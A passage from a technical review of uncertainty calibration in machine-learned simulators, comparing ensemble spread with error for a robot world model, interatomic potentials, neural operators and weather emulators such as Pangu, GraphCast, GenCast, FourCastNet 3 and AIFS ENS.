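$$\mathbb E|e|=\frac{2}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\int_0^\infty e\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{e^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)de=\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\approx0.80\,\sigma$$

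so a calibrated ensemble scores 0.80. The released network scored 8.3 one step ahead and 15.1 over eight steps. If the errors are normal, these correspond to spread-skill ratios of about 0.10 and 0.05.

Another measure of the shortfall is how many times larger the spread would have to be for 68% of outcomes to fall within one spread of the prediction. That is the share expected when errors are normally distributed and the spread is calibrated. Each row covers all steps up to the one shown.

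| Steps ahead | Time | Outcomes within one spread | Factor needed to cover 68% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 s | 16% | 6.6 |
| 100 | 2 s | 4.6% | 31 |
| 368 | 7.4 s | 3.6% | 42 |

No file records which data the released network was trained on, so it may have been trained on these same episodes. In Singh's own models, testing on training episodes made little difference one step ahead but made the ensemble look better at 100 steps, so the released network's true shortfall at 100 steps could be even larger.

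The shared layers cause part of the overconfidence. The five heads all take their input from one common network, so the members share 89% of their parameters and any mistake in the common network biases all of them. Singh compared ensembles of this kind with five networks trained separately. On four held-out trajectories, the squared error one step ahead was 7.6 times what the spread implied with shared layers and 2.6 times with separate networks (spread-skill ratios of 0.36 and 0.62). Over 100 steps, separate training improved the ratio of error to spread by a factor of 1.8 on 20 held-out trajectories. The separate networks had 3.5 times as many parameters in total, so sharing may not explain the whole difference. They were also still overconfident, possibly because networks with the same design and data make some of the same mistakes.

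The way the released code runs a rollout is a bigger problem at long lead times. After every step, it averages the five heads' predictions and feeds the average back to all of them, so the spread at step 100 reflects only their disagreement about a single step. When Singh let each head continue from its own prediction, as weather ensembles do, the share of outcomes within one spread over 100 steps rose from 4.6% to 33%. This closed three-quarters of the gap between spread and error on a logarithmic scale, which would, for example, turn a 16-fold shortfall into a twofold one.

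Each head also predicts a variance, but RWM-U doesn't use it in the penalty. Using it would not have helped, because the loss is the squared error of a random draw from the head's predicted distribution, which is lowest when the variance is zero, as the section on training losses showed. One step ahead, the predicted standard deviation was 1,827 times smaller than the error.

### A useful ranking with the wrong scale

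Even so, the robot ensemble's disagreement gives a moderate amount of information about which predictions are worse. Over 100 steps, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.90, where 1 would be a perfect ordering. Much of that arises because both grow along a rollout, so a simple step counter would also correlate with the error. When Singh held the rollout and forecast depth fixed, the correlation fell to 0.42, with a 95% interval from 0.32 to 0.58. Disagreement also ranked errors better than the size of the network's own predicted step, another readily available signal.

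RWM-U's penalty needs slightly more than a ranking. The developer multiplies the disagreement by a fixed weight, which could correct a constant shortfall, but the factor needed grows from 6.6 to 31 over the 100 steps in which the policy practises. A weight chosen from one-step errors would therefore be almost five times too small over the full rollout. The weight doesn't carry over between simulators either. In some simulators whose heads disagreed more than the released network's, the same penalty led policies to end their imagined episodes at once.

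Singh also tried a separate multiplier for each horizon, fitted on nine episodes and tested on the tenth. This brought the released network's coverage within ten points of 68% at every horizon. But at twice the spread, coverage over 100 steps was 84% instead of 95%, because a single multiplier can't correct for occasional very large errors. The same method calibrated Singh's own models in only 72 of 180 tests on unseen episodes, though their pooled coverage over 100 steps was 67%.

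### Forces between atoms

An interatomic potential gives the energy of an arrangement of atoms and the force on each one. Quantum-mechanical calculations, usually with density functional theory (DFT), can give both, but they are too slow for large systems or long simulations, so chemists train networks to replace them. A converged DFT calculation gives the same answer every time, so any spread has to describe the network's own errors, as with the smoke simulation.

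In *On the Quality of Uncertainty Estimates from Neural Network Potential Ensembles*, Kahle and Zipoli (2021) trained eight networks for each of several systems and tested them partly on hotter or higher-energy arrangements than those in the training data. For aluminium and water, the force errors were about ten times the spread. The table shows the multiple of the spread that covers 90% of the force errors. The value for a perfect ensemble is calculated for eight members and normally distributed errors, using Kahle and Zipoli's definition of spread, which divides by *n*.

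| System | Multiple that covers 90% of errors |
|---|---|
| Perfect ensemble | 2.1 |
| Benzene molecule | 1.4 |
| Liquid water | 7.7 |
| Aluminium surface | 14 |

The benzene ensemble's spread was, if anything, slightly too large for its real error. But this ensemble used a different kind of network from the other two, so we can't tell whether the molecule or the network caused the difference.

An experiment with two atoms shows that a shared bias can come from the activation function, the simple nonlinear step inside each unit of a network. Kahle and Zipoli trained eight networks on the energy at ten distances. Beyond those distances, all eight drifted away from the true curve together. At large distances, the predicted energies were too low with one type of activation function and too high with another. Choosing the function at random for each unit made the networks disagree more, as they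 should, where they had no data.

More data doesn't remove this kind of bias. Perez, Subramanyam and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Misspecified Machine Learned Interatomic Potentials*, argue that the main problem is often misspecification, meaning that no single choice of parameters can reproduce all the training data. Suppose someone fits an ensemble of straight lines to the curve *y* = *x*² between −1 and 1. With unlimited data, every fit is the same flat line at *y* = 1/3, so the ensemble has no spread, but its root-mean-square error is 0.30.

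Perez and colleagues instead start by finding, for each training value, the parameters that reproduce it exactly while fitting the rest as well as possible. They then draw ensemble members from the smallest box that contains all these parameter sets. For tungsten, the resulting ranges were slightly too wide, but they contained the DFT answer in every test, including crystal and defect properties that were not in the training data. The calculation takes little compute because the tungsten potential is linear in its parameters.

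A simpler way to reduce shared mistakes is to combine networks of different designs. *Heterogeneous Ensemble Enables a Universal Uncertainty Metric for Atomistic Foundation Models* (2025) combines eleven general-purpose potentials. On a large test set of materials, the ensemble's uncertainty had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the force error and, without any correction, was close to it in size. The ensemble mean was no more accurate than the best single potential, so the benefit of combining them was the uncertainty estimate.

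Variety among the networks doesn't guarantee the right amount of spread, though. In *Uncertainty Calibration in Molecular Machine Learning*, Garain, Pinheiro and colleagues (2026) trained eight networks with different settings to predict a measure of a molecule's size, and the ensemble had too much spread. Some settings may have produced worse networks, which would add disagreement unrelated to the errors of the mean prediction.

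Sharing layers doesn't always make the spread unreliable either. *How to Train a Shallow Ensemble* (2026) studies potentials whose members share most of their network, as in the robot simulator. When the loss scored the spread only for energies, the force spread was wrong by amounts that depended on the chemical element. Including force uncertainty in the loss removed these differences. The loss can evidently train the shared layers so that the members disagree where they should, but RWM-U's loss doesn't do this.

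### Beyond the training data

In *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials*, Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested carbon potentials on atomic arrangements both similar to the training data and far from it. They made 100-member ensembles in four ways: changing the starting weights, resampling the training data, using dropout, and taking snapshots of one network at different stages of training.

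On test data similar to the training data, average spread and average error were mostly similar in size. The ensemble trained on resampled data had the strongest correlation between spread and error, but it was overconfident about forces. Kurniawan and colleagues think this is because many training examples are successive moments of the same simulation, so leaving some out changes little when near-copies remain.

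To test the ensembles beyond their training data, the researchers compressed and stretched perfect crystals of graphene, graphite and diamond, and compared the predicted energies, but not forces, with DFT. As the crystals became less like the training data, the spread rose at first, but more slowly than the error. With further distortion, the spread levelled off or fell while the error kept growing. This happened with all four methods, and ensembles of a more modern type of network were also overconfident. For diamond, most of the DFT energies lay more than one spread from the ensemble mean.

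The straight-line example shows why error can grow faster than disagreement. The fitted lines spread apart as *x* increases, but none of them can curve. Suppose limited data make their slopes vary with a standard deviation of 0.1. Between *x* = 2 and *x* = 4, the spread doubles from about 0.2 to 0.4, while the error more than quadruples from 3.7 to 15.7.

This can't explain a spread that falls. Kurniawan and colleagues suspected the activation function, because its output flattens for extreme inputs, which could make all the networks stop responding. The outputs had flattened for highly compressed graphene, but they had also flattened near the normal spacing, where the networks worked well. The cause remains unknown. Raising the dropout rate widened the spread for stretched diamond but had little effect on compressed diamond. At 80% dropout, the networks no longer learned the shape of the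 energy curve.

Tan, Urata and colleagues (2023) had earlier reported more encouraging results on ranking in *Single-model uncertainty quantification in neural network potentials*. Ensembles consistently ranked uncertainties well on inputs outside the training domain, and methods that used one network and needed less computation didn't consistently beat them. The two results can both be right if disagreement is good for detecting unfamiliar inputs but poor for measuring how unfamiliar they are. In the carbon tests, the spread could be small either because the prediction was safe or because the input was so far from the data that the networks no longer disagreed.

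For emulators of differential equations, the evidence on unfamiliar inputs is weaker. In the largest study, *Diagnosing Epistemic Uncertainty in Neural Operators* (2026), Yen, Fu and colleagues trained about 46,000 networks that each turn one function into another. In one example, the input is a polynomial *u* and the output is 0.5*u*′ + 2*u*². For each architecture and grid, they trained 750 networks, one for each combination of 15 sets of starting weights and 50 training sets. The starting weights usually explained most of the variation in average error between networks. With a fine enough grid, they could estimate how that average error varied across all 750 networks from just the 15 trained on one dataset.

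The same 15 networks gave much less reliable estimates for individual test functions. Their estimates of the 80th-percentile error often missed the true value by more than 10%. Changing the starting weights can't show how a different training set would change the results, and this matters more for a single function than for an average over many. Yen and colleagues calculated these errors from the known answers, so they measured how errors vary between training runs and didn't test whether the networks' disagreement matches their error.

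They also drew the test functions from the same distribution as the training functions. The closest result for a fluid is the BridgeSRDA test with most of the sensors removed, where the error grew far more than the spread. The ensemble members in that test came from one network, so it doesn't show how separately trained networks would behave. A direct test would be to train the smoke emulator several times on buoyancies from 0.2 to 0.8, run the resulting networks at 0.9, 1.0 and 1.2, and plot error and spread against distance from the training range.

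### Choosing new simulations to run

Some uses need only the ranking, such as choosing the simulations that will teach the emulator most when a developer can run only a limited number for training. *Learning Where to Simulate* (Cesar, Dymchenko and colleagues, 2026) does this while the emulator is still training. A small diffusion model learns which simulation settings have high disagreement between two networks and proposes similar ones. The method still draws some settings uniformly at random so that no region is neglected.

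The program subtracts the disagreement's recent average and divides by its recent standard deviation before using it. This cancels any constant factor, so a spread ten times too small would lead to the same simulations.

Cesar and colleagues tested the method on three two-dimensional systems and three network architectures, with 10,000 simulations each. Compared with uniform sampling, choosing simulations by disagreement reduced the largest one-step error by a factor of 1.47 on average and the 99th percentile by a factor of 1.32. The mean error got about 4% worse, which is understandable because the method runs fewer simulations of the easy cases that make up most of the test set.

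Choosing by the training loss worked better than choosing by disagreement. It reduced the same two errors by factors of 1.64 and 1.42, and the results varied less between runs. Two networks give a noisy estimate of disagreement, and during training the true answer is available, so the developer can measure the error directly. Disagreement has a clearer advantage when nobody has yet run the simulation, as when a chemist must decide which of thousands of candidate arrangements to send for a DFT calculation. Even then the gain isn't certain. In Kahle and Zipoli's tests, picking arrangements by disagreement helped for water but was hardly better than picking at random for aluminium.

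The scale of the spread matters when a rule uses a fixed threshold. Many chemists run a simulation with the network and do a new quantum-mechanical calculation whenever the spread exceeds a limit. For aluminium, Kahle and Zipoli found that a limit of 10 millielectronvolts per ångström (meV/Å) on the spread allowed force errors of about 100 meV/Å. When the spread is too large, the same rule triggers unnecessary calculations. Garain and colleagues needed over 20% fewer calculations after they corrected the scale of their ensembles' spread.

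## Weather ensembles made by perturbing deterministic emulators

The leading weather emulators of 2022 and 2023 gave only one forecast for each starting state, because their developers trained them on squared or absolute error. Researchers tried to turn them into ensembles by varying the starting state, the network or both. These ensembles can be tested more strictly than most learned simulators of robots or molecules, because decades of weather records are available.

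### Forecasting the past

A retrospective forecast, or hindcast, starts from a past date that the developers withheld from training. The evaluator runs the emulator forward and compares the result with the reanalysis for the following days. Choices made after training, such as the size of the perturbations, should be tuned on a separate period from the test, because an ensemble whose spread was tuned to match the error in one year will pass a test on that year. Mahesh, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Huge ensembles*, therefore trained on data from 1979 to 2016, tuned on 2018, and tested on 732 start times in 2020 and on the summer of 2023.

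Hindcasts are slightly easier than live forecasts. A reanalysis also uses observations from after the start time, which a live forecaster doesn't have (Brenowitz, Cohen and colleagues, 2024, *A Practical Probabilistic Benchmark for AI Weather Models*).

### How physics-based centres make members

ECMWF estimates the current weather 50 times, each time perturbing the observations and the forecast model. The differences among the estimates show how uncertain the starting state is. The operational ensemble also adds singular vectors, the patterns that a linearised version of the model amplifies most. During the forecast, ECMWF represents the model's own errors by randomly varying uncertain parameters in the formulas for unresolved processes, such as convection. Until November 2024, it instead multiplied the estimated effects of those processes by random factors that varied smoothly across the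 map.

### Errors that grow too slowly

Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, put ECMWF's starting perturbations into Huawei's emulator Pangu-Weather and into ICON, a physics-based model with a similar grid. They ran five forecasts with each model from 26 June 2021 and measured the variance of the wind at an altitude of about 9 kilometres.

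ICON's variance grew by a factor of about 1.7 a day from the start. Pangu's fell on the first day, by about half if the published growth figures are consistent, and then grew by a factor of 2.2 a day. After three days, ICON's variance was 1.9 times Pangu's, so Pangu's spread was 27% smaller.

They then shrank the perturbations to a thousandth of their size. Physics-based models amplify such small differences quickly, because thunderstorms soon develop differently and disturb ever larger weather systems. This is the butterfly effect, and it limits how far ahead anyone can forecast, however accurate the starting state. Pangu amplified the small differences hardly any faster than the large ones. After three days, its variance was five orders of magnitude below ICON's, so its spread was about 300 times smaller.

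Newer emulators have the same fault. In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2026) repeated the test with six emulators. Pangu and Aurora showed no fast growth of small perturbations. GraphCast, FourCastNet 2, NeuralGCM and, with its random noise held fixed, GenCast showed some, but it came from numerical noise and, unlike in ICON, didn't follow areas of rain. In FourCastNet 2 and NeuralGCM, it disappeared when the networks ran on a CPU instead of a GPU.

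The test with tiny perturbations is artificial. Selz and Craig estimate that the butterfly effect would dominate only if starting errors fell to about a tenth of today's. From the third day on, all the emulators amplified differences at about the same rate as ICON. Pangu's loss of spread on the first day matters more for ordinary ensembles than its response to tiny perturbations.

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model*, question the accepted limit on how far ahead weather can be predicted. They adjusted GraphCast's starting states to make the later forecasts as accurate as possible, which cut the ten-day error by an average of 86% and preserved some skill beyond 30 days. The adjustment requires knowing the later weather, so it can't be used for real forecasts. The result alone doesn't show whether the atmosphere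 is that predictable or only GraphCast is.

### How smoothing removes spread

Pangu's first step smooths away much of the detail smaller than about 500 kilometres. ECMWF's perturbations are strongest around that scale, so the step also removes part of the ensemble's initial spread.

A simple calculation shows why squared-error training encourages this. Suppose a weather feature has variance *V*, the training data record it with an independent error of variance *E*, and the atmosphere multiplies the feature by *a* in one step. Let λ = *V*/(*V* + *E*), the share of the recorded variance that is real. The forecast that minimises squared error multiplies the recorded feature by *a*λ, not *a*, because part of what it receives is error. If a forecaster then makes a large ensemble by perturbing the input with the correct variance *E*,

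$$\text{spread}^2=a^2\lambda^2E,\qquad \text{error}^2=a^2\lambda E,\qquad \frac{\text{spread}}{\text{error}}=\sqrt{\lambda}$$

The ratio of ensemble spread to forecast error is 0.71 when error makes up half the recorded variance and 0.95 when it makes up only a tenth. The ratio falls short of 1 even though the perturbations are the right size and no forecast could be more accurate. Large weather systems should therefore lose less spread than small ones, because observations capture them well. Dividing the perturbations by √λ, where λ is the share of recorded variance that isn't error, would bring the ratio to 1, but the emulator would still respond too weakly to any given difference in starting conditions.

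Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, argue that emulators amplify small differences too slowly mainly because their training data lack detail, not because they are trained with squared error. They trained networks of identical design on Lorenz '96, all with squared error. Networks given only the slow variables, at long time steps, amplified small differences slowly. Networks also given the fast variables, at the solver's own time step, amplified them at least as quickly as the true equations do, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

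Pangu's four published networks, which take steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours, show the same trade-off. The one-hour network amplified small differences quickly, but its forecasts stayed skilful for only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 days for the 24-hour network. At the smallest scales, the differences between its ensemble members also grew larger than the variation in ERA5 allows, so their fast growth isn't necessarily realistic.

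The two explanations overlap. Training on squared error makes a network average over whatever its input doesn't determine, which blurs its forecasts. If the data were complete and exact, there would be nothing to average over. But Hassanzadeh and colleagues also found slow growth in diffusion emulators, which produce sharp fields, so removing the blur would probably not be enough to correct the slow growth.

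### Early attempts to add spread

*WeatherBench Probability* (2022) extended a benchmark for single forecasts to probabilistic ones and trained three kinds of network as baselines. The kind that relied on dropout alone gave far too little spread. The other two predicted a distribution directly and were fairly reliable, though less skilful than ECMWF's ensemble.

In *Calibration of Large Neural Weather Models*, Graubner, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2022) perturbed both the starting state and the parameters of the first FourCastNet, a method that works on an already trained network. They describe their initial results as "approaching" ECMWF's ensemble in CRPS and in the match between spread and error.

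The kind of perturbation affects how well an ensemble scores, but a better kind doesn't guarantee enough spread. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of three kinds for Pangu: Gaussian noise, ECMWF's perturbations, and random fields designed to keep the variables in physical balance. The balanced fields gave the best CRPS, but all three ensembles underestimated the uncertainty.

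### Bred vectors

Breeding lets the forecast model choose the shape of its own perturbations:

1. Add a small random field to a recorded state from before the start date.
2. Run the model one step from the perturbed state and one step from the original.
3. Subtract the second forecast from the first.
4. Rescale the difference to a chosen size and add it to the next recorded state.
5. Repeat until the start date, then use the final difference as the perturbation.

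Suppose the random field contains two patterns of equal size. If one grows by half in each step and the other shrinks by a fifth, the first will be 6.6 times as large as the second after three steps. Rescaling keeps the field's total size fixed, so the growing pattern makes up more and more of it. The US National Centers for Environmental Prediction began using bred vectors in 1992. But separate breeding runs can converge on similar patterns, and *Stochastically perturbed bred vectors* (2020) notes that a single vector may then capture most of the ensemble's variability.

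In an emulator, breeding finds the patterns that grow fastest in the network, which may differ from those that grow fastest in the atmosphere. It also drops patterns the network would smooth away, which probably explains why it produces more spread than simple noise.

Baño-Medina and colleagues combined six bred vectors with 90 networks to make 540 members. *Harnessing AI data-driven global weather models for climate attribution* (2024) explains that the 90 networks are snapshots of the weights at different stages of training, which avoids 90 separate training runs. *Toward Calibrated Ensembles of Neural Weather Model Forecasts* (2025), a summary from their institute, CW3E, says that one GPU produces a five-day forecast with all 540 members in five minutes. It also reports that the spread closely matches the error and that the ensemble's performance rivals that of ECMWF's, but gives no ratios.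 According to Mahesh and colleagues, the test covered 50 start dates between 10 January and 28 February, so it provides little evidence about other seasons.

The 540 members are also far from independent, because all 90 networks start from the same six perturbed states. If half the variance comes from the starting states and half from the networks, and the two add, the ensemble mean is about as noisy as the mean of 11 independent members. With only six starting states, the ensemble spread also understates the variance they contribute. With this split, the two effects together would give an otherwise perfect ensemble a spread-skill ratio of about 0.92, and the usual correction for 540 members would hardly change it.

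### Lagged ensembles

To compare emulators fairly, an evaluator has to perturb them all in the same way, but a perturbation that suits one may not suit another. Brenowitz and colleagues avoided the problem with lagged ensembles, which use forecasts started at successive times as the members. For a target time *t* and a nominal start *t*<sub>0</sub>, member *m* is

$$x_m=\text{forecast for }t\text{ started at }t_0-12m\text{ hours},\qquad m=-4,\ldots,4$$

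For a five-day forecast, the nine members have lead times from three to seven days. Some members start after the nominal date, so the method works only for hindcasts. It requires only an archive of single forecasts, without perturbations or tuning.

The members of a lagged ensemble aren't exchangeable, since the newer forecasts are more accurate, so the target for the spread-skill ratio is no longer exactly 1. Brenowitz and colleagues instead used a lagged ensemble of ECMWF's physics-based forecasts as the standard. They also checked that the method reflects real ensemble performance. At five days, the lagged ensemble's CRPS had a correlation of 0.82 across start dates with the CRPS of ECMWF's operational ensemble.

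On hindcasts for 2018, GraphCast's single forecasts were more accurate than Pangu's, but the two emulators' lagged ensembles had nearly the same CRPS. GraphCast's ensemble also had less spread relative to its error. Brenowitz and colleagues suspected that this was because GraphCast was trained on rollouts of up to three days.

They tested the idea on SFNO, a Fourier neural operator adapted to the globe. They took a network trained on single six-hour steps and continued training it on rollouts of up to 11 steps. Longer rollouts reduced the error of single forecasts, but they also sharply reduced the spread relative to the error of the ensemble mean. The abstract describes this as a loss of probabilistic skill, but the experiment clearly showed harm only to the spread. The CRPS still improved, though much less than the single-forecast error.

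An emulator can reduce the error of a single forecast without adding information, by smoothing away detail it can't predict. At long lead times, this can cut the error by up to 29%, because one member of a perfect ensemble has √2 times the error of the ensemble mean. The emulator's forecasts from different start times then differ less from one another than the possible weather outcomes do.

SFNO first reduces its input to a coarser grid, and Brenowitz and colleagues also varied this reduction from sixfold to none. Less reduction gave more spread for the same error, but no significant gain in accuracy. Training without reduction took 89 hours on 64 GPUs, compared with 8 hours for a twofold reduction.

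### Huge ensembles

Mahesh and colleagues built on these results. They used lagged ensembles to compare three sizes of SFNO and chose the largest, which had 1.1 billion parameters and only a twofold reduction, because its ratio was closest to 1. They also avoided training on rollouts. Their ensemble members still lost some fine detail in the first day but didn't become blurrier after that.

The ensemble combines 29 networks, each trained from scratch, with one bred vector per network. Each network produces two forecasts, one with the vector added to the starting state and one with it subtracted, for 58 members in all. Breeding starts from noise that is smooth over about 500 kilometres, added only to the height of the 500-hectopascal pressure surface. The emulator then spreads the disturbance to its other variables. Mahesh and colleagues set the size of each variable's perturbation to 0.35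 times the emulator's typical error at 48 hours, a factor they tuned on data from 2018.

They chose 29 networks because the measured spread levelled off at about that number. But they had already corrected the variance for the number of networks, so its expected value should hardly depend on how many they used. The plateau probably means only that the estimate had become stable. As the previous section showed, adding networks would not reveal an error that all the networks share.

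In tests on 2018 data, the ensemble had too little spread at short lead times when it used 29 networks without bred vectors, and too little at three to five days when it used bred vectors with only one network. Using both brought the ratio of spread to error closer to 1. On the 2020 hindcasts, four of the five variables shown still had too little spread early in the forecast, but their ratios approached 1 at longer lead times and were comparable to those of ECMWF's ensemble.

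The ensemble was somewhat less accurate than ECMWF's. For four of five variables, its CRPS was as high as that of an ECMWF forecast with a lead time 12 to 18 hours longer, and for near-surface wind the two were equally accurate. In summer 2023, its forecasts of extreme heat were about as reliable as ECMWF's at five and ten days. But at ten days, forecasts that gave more than a 50% chance of extreme wind or cold were not reliable.

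The second part of the project studies very rare events, using 128 bred vectors per network for a total of 7,424 members. Adding members reduces sampling noise but doesn't correct errors in the spread, which matter most for rare events. Suppose the truth is normally distributed and the ensemble's spread is 10% too small. For an event at least 3.5 standard deviations above the mean, the ensemble would give a probability of about 1 in 20,000, when the real probability is 1 in 4,300. At one standard deviation, it would give 13% instead of 16%.

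### What tuning can hide

A developer can correct the average spread by enlarging the starting perturbations, even if differences between ensemble members then grow at the wrong rate. In Selz and Craig's 2023 experiment, making Pangu's perturbations 38% larger would have matched its spread to ICON's after three days. But if ICON is right, the ensemble would have started with 38% too much spread and had about a quarter too little after one day, errors that a test at three days alone would miss.

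Good ratios at long lead times are weak evidence of realistic error growth. Once the members no longer depend on their starting state, an unbiased ensemble has a ratio of 1 if its members vary as much as real weather, however they diverged. Mahesh and colleagues' ensemble was close to this point by day 15, when its mean had as much error as a forecast based only on the usual climate. The ratios for the first few days and for separate ranges of spatial scale are harder to get right by tuning one factor.

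The tuning also fits the perturbation size to the starting errors of a particular period. If better observations halved those errors, the developer would have to retune the size, and could not tell from a network with the wrong sensitivity how much to change it.

Selz and Craig see no sign that the emulators' lack of a butterfly effect harms ordinary forecasts today. They think it could matter in rare situations such as widespread thunderstorms over North America, where small errors may grow unusually fast. Rodwell found too little ensemble spread in ECMWF's 12-hour forecasts under these conditions. A spread-error ratio averaged over the globe and a year could easily hide the same shortfall in an emulator, so the hindcasts for those days need a separate test.

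## Weather emulators trained to be probabilistic

Price and colleagues compared GenCast, their diffusion emulator, with an ensemble made from GraphCast, which predicts single values and is trained on squared error. Both ensembles started from ERA5 with the same perturbations, taken from parallel analyses that ECMWF produces alongside ERA5. GraphCast also received smooth random perturbations, sized to give the best CRPS. Even so, its spread-skill ratio was consistently below 1 and its rank histograms were U-shaped. GenCast's ratios were usually close to 1 and its histograms mostly flat. The two models also differ in architecture, but the result matches what theory predicts from their training losses.

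Several other developers have trained weather emulators to produce ensembles. One of the newest and smallest, from November 2026, is *Sonny-ENS* (Cheon, 2026), which has three networks with 69 million parameters each. Training all three took 2.7 GPU-days, compared with 490 chip-days for FGN. The table compares the main systems. Their tests used different years, starting data and numbers of members, so small differences between the ratios mean little.

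| System | Source of noise | Loss | Members compared in training | Starting state in the test | Test period, members | Spread-skill ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenCast | New noise field for every 12-hour step | Squared error in removing noise | None | ERA5 with perturbations | 2019, 50 | Usually close to 1 |
| AIFS ENS version 1 (the AIFS-CRPS method) | Random numbers fed into the network | Almost-fair CRPS | — | Perturbed analyses | October 2025 to May 2026, 50 | Well above 1 at first, close to 1 after about day 10 (500 hPa wind speed) |
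| FGN | 32 random numbers per step; four networks | Fair CRPS at each grid cell | — | Operational analysis | 2022, 64 | — |
| FourCastNet 3 | Random fields that persist between steps | CRPS for grid cells and for waves | 16, then 2, then 4 | ERA5, unperturbed | 2020, 50 | Above 1 up to 24 hours, below 1 until about 200 hours, then close to 1 |
| Sonny-ENS | Dropout; three networks | Fair CRPS | 2 | ERA5, unperturbed | 2020, 51 | 0.987 to 0.996 (average of five upper-air variables) |
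| End-to-end ensemble | Noise in the encoder, dropout in the forecast step | Fair CRPS | 7 | Raw observations | 2018, 49 | 1.03 at day 1, 0.93 at day 10 (average of six variables) |

### The disagreement over GenCast

Bonev and colleagues plotted GenCast's ratios beside those of FourCastNet 3 and called GenCast "predominantly overdispersive". Price and colleagues had described it as well calibrated. Both descriptions can be right if the excess spread is small, because an emulator with 5% too much spread at most lead times is mostly overdispersed but still has a ratio close to 1. GenCast's excess is probably small. Cheon calculated ratios for the 2020 forecasts in WeatherBench 2, a public archive of forecasts and scores that includes GenCast. For the ensembles other than Sonny-ENS, the average ratio over five upper-air variables differed from 1 by 0.015 to 0.106.

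The tests also started forecasts at different times of day. ERA5 combines observations in 12-hour windows that end at 09 and 21 UTC, so its state at 06 or 18 UTC uses observations from up to three hours later, while its state at 00 or 12 UTC uses observations from up to nine hours later. Price and colleagues started their forecasts at 06 and 18 UTC to avoid this advantage, and they found that GenCast scores better when started at 00 and 12 UTC. Bonev and colleagues used the 2020 scores from WeatherBench 2, whose forecasts start at 00 and 12 UTC. A better starting state lowers the error, which raises the ratio of spread to error unless the spread falls by the same proportion. The perturbations may also be smaller at those hours, so the start times could explain only part of the difference.

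GenCast's ensemble may also include some of the starting uncertainty twice. The model was trained to predict one ERA5 state from the two before it, so its learned scatter already includes the effect of ERA5's errors on the next state, and perturbing the starting state adds more scatter. If the learned noise alone gives a variance equal to the squared error, and the perturbations add 10% to the variance without changing the error, the spread-to-error ratio becomes √1.1, or 1.05. Price and colleagues got their best CRPS with the perturbations except at the shortest lead times, where double counting would do the most harm. Their sampler also adds noise between denoising steps, 5% stronger than the nominal amount, which could widen the ensemble a little more.

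Bonev and colleagues suggest a different cause, the training objective. Results from other diffusion emulators don't support a simple version of this explanation, in which diffusion training always pushes the spread in the same direction. HRRRCast had too little spread, while the rainfall model in *RainAtlas* had too much on randomly chosen areas.

### FourCastNet 3 in the first week

The noise in FourCastNet 3 consists of random fields on the sphere with several length scales and timescales, and each field partly persists from one six-hour step to the next. In the Lorenz '96 experiments, noise of this kind brought the spread closer to the error. FourCastNet 3 still has too little spread from about 24 to 200 hours. Its rank histograms change in the same way as its ratios. They are dome-shaped at 6 hours and U-shaped from 24 hours, then gradually flatten.

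Bias may explain some of the apparent shortfall. The histograms for temperature and geopotential (a measure of the height of a pressure surface) are slightly lopsided. Maps of the average error show that the forecasts are slightly too cold about 1.5 kilometres up and that their geopotential is too low near the equator.

The loss could also explain why the ensemble has too little spread later in the forecast. About 96% of the training updates used the plain CRPS with 16 members, which in the earlier normal example favours a spread 11% too small. But those updates trained the network to predict a single six-hour step, and at six hours the ensemble has too much spread. Bonev and colleagues point instead to the unperturbed starting state and suggest adding bred vectors. Their explanation fits the timing better, because a forecast that starts from ERA5 shares ERA5's errors, and a comparison with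 ERA5 six hours later hardly reveals them. These errors affect the measured error only as the forecast and the reanalysis diverge.

### Too much spread in AIFS ENS

The clearest evidence on ECMWF's operational emulator, AIFS ENS, comes from *Hybrid ensemble forecasting combining physics-based and machine-learning predictions through spectral nudging* (Polichtchouk, Lang and colleagues, 2026). The study scored the emulator on 207 start dates as a comparison for a hybrid system. The hybrid pulled each member of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble towards its own member of an experimental version of AIFS ENS, but only in patterns larger than about 2,000 kilometres.

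For wind speed at 500 hPa, about 5.5 kilometres up, AIFS ENS had substantially too much spread at short lead times in the tropics and in both hemispheres. The excess shrank with lead time. Beyond about day 10, spread matched error more closely in AIFS ENS than in either the physics-based or the combined ensemble.

The choice of reference can't fully explain the excess spread, because the researchers compared all three ensembles with the same ECMWF analysis and the physics-based ensemble had no comparable excess. In the tropics, the physics-based ensemble had too little spread in the first days. Lang and Magnusson's explanation fits better. They suggest that the emulator inherited starting perturbations designed for a model with larger errors. For example, if the perturbations give both models a spread of 1 after a day, and the error is 1 for the physics-based model but 0.8 for the emulator,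 the emulator's ratio of spread to error would be 1.25.

Polichtchouk and colleagues suggest that the excess may be concentrated in patterns smaller than 2,000 kilometres, where AIFS ENS has more spread than the other two ensembles. The combined ensemble gives this some support. It took its large-scale flow from a related emulator with the same starting perturbations as the physics-based ensemble, yet its ratio of spread to error stayed close to that of the physics-based ensemble. This evidence is limited because the pull towards the emulator reached full strength only after about 12 hours, and the emulator was coarser than the operational version. Computing the ratio separately for large and small patterns would show whether the excess is concentrated in the small ones.

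The two explanations are compatible, since perturbations can add spread at small scales. These forecasts came from the earlier version of AIFS ENS. Version 2 starts from an unperturbed analysis, so if the perturbations caused the early excess spread, most of it should have disappeared in that version.

The same ensemble has far too little spread for the strongest winds in tropical cyclones. Beyond 12 hours, its forecasts of a cyclone's maximum wind were 23 to 30 knots (12 to 15 metres per second) too weak, partly because a grid of about 28 kilometres can't resolve a storm's core. Every member shares this bias. Widening or narrowing the whole ensemble by one factor would make one of the two faults worse.

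### Sonny-ENS: a ratio of almost exactly 1

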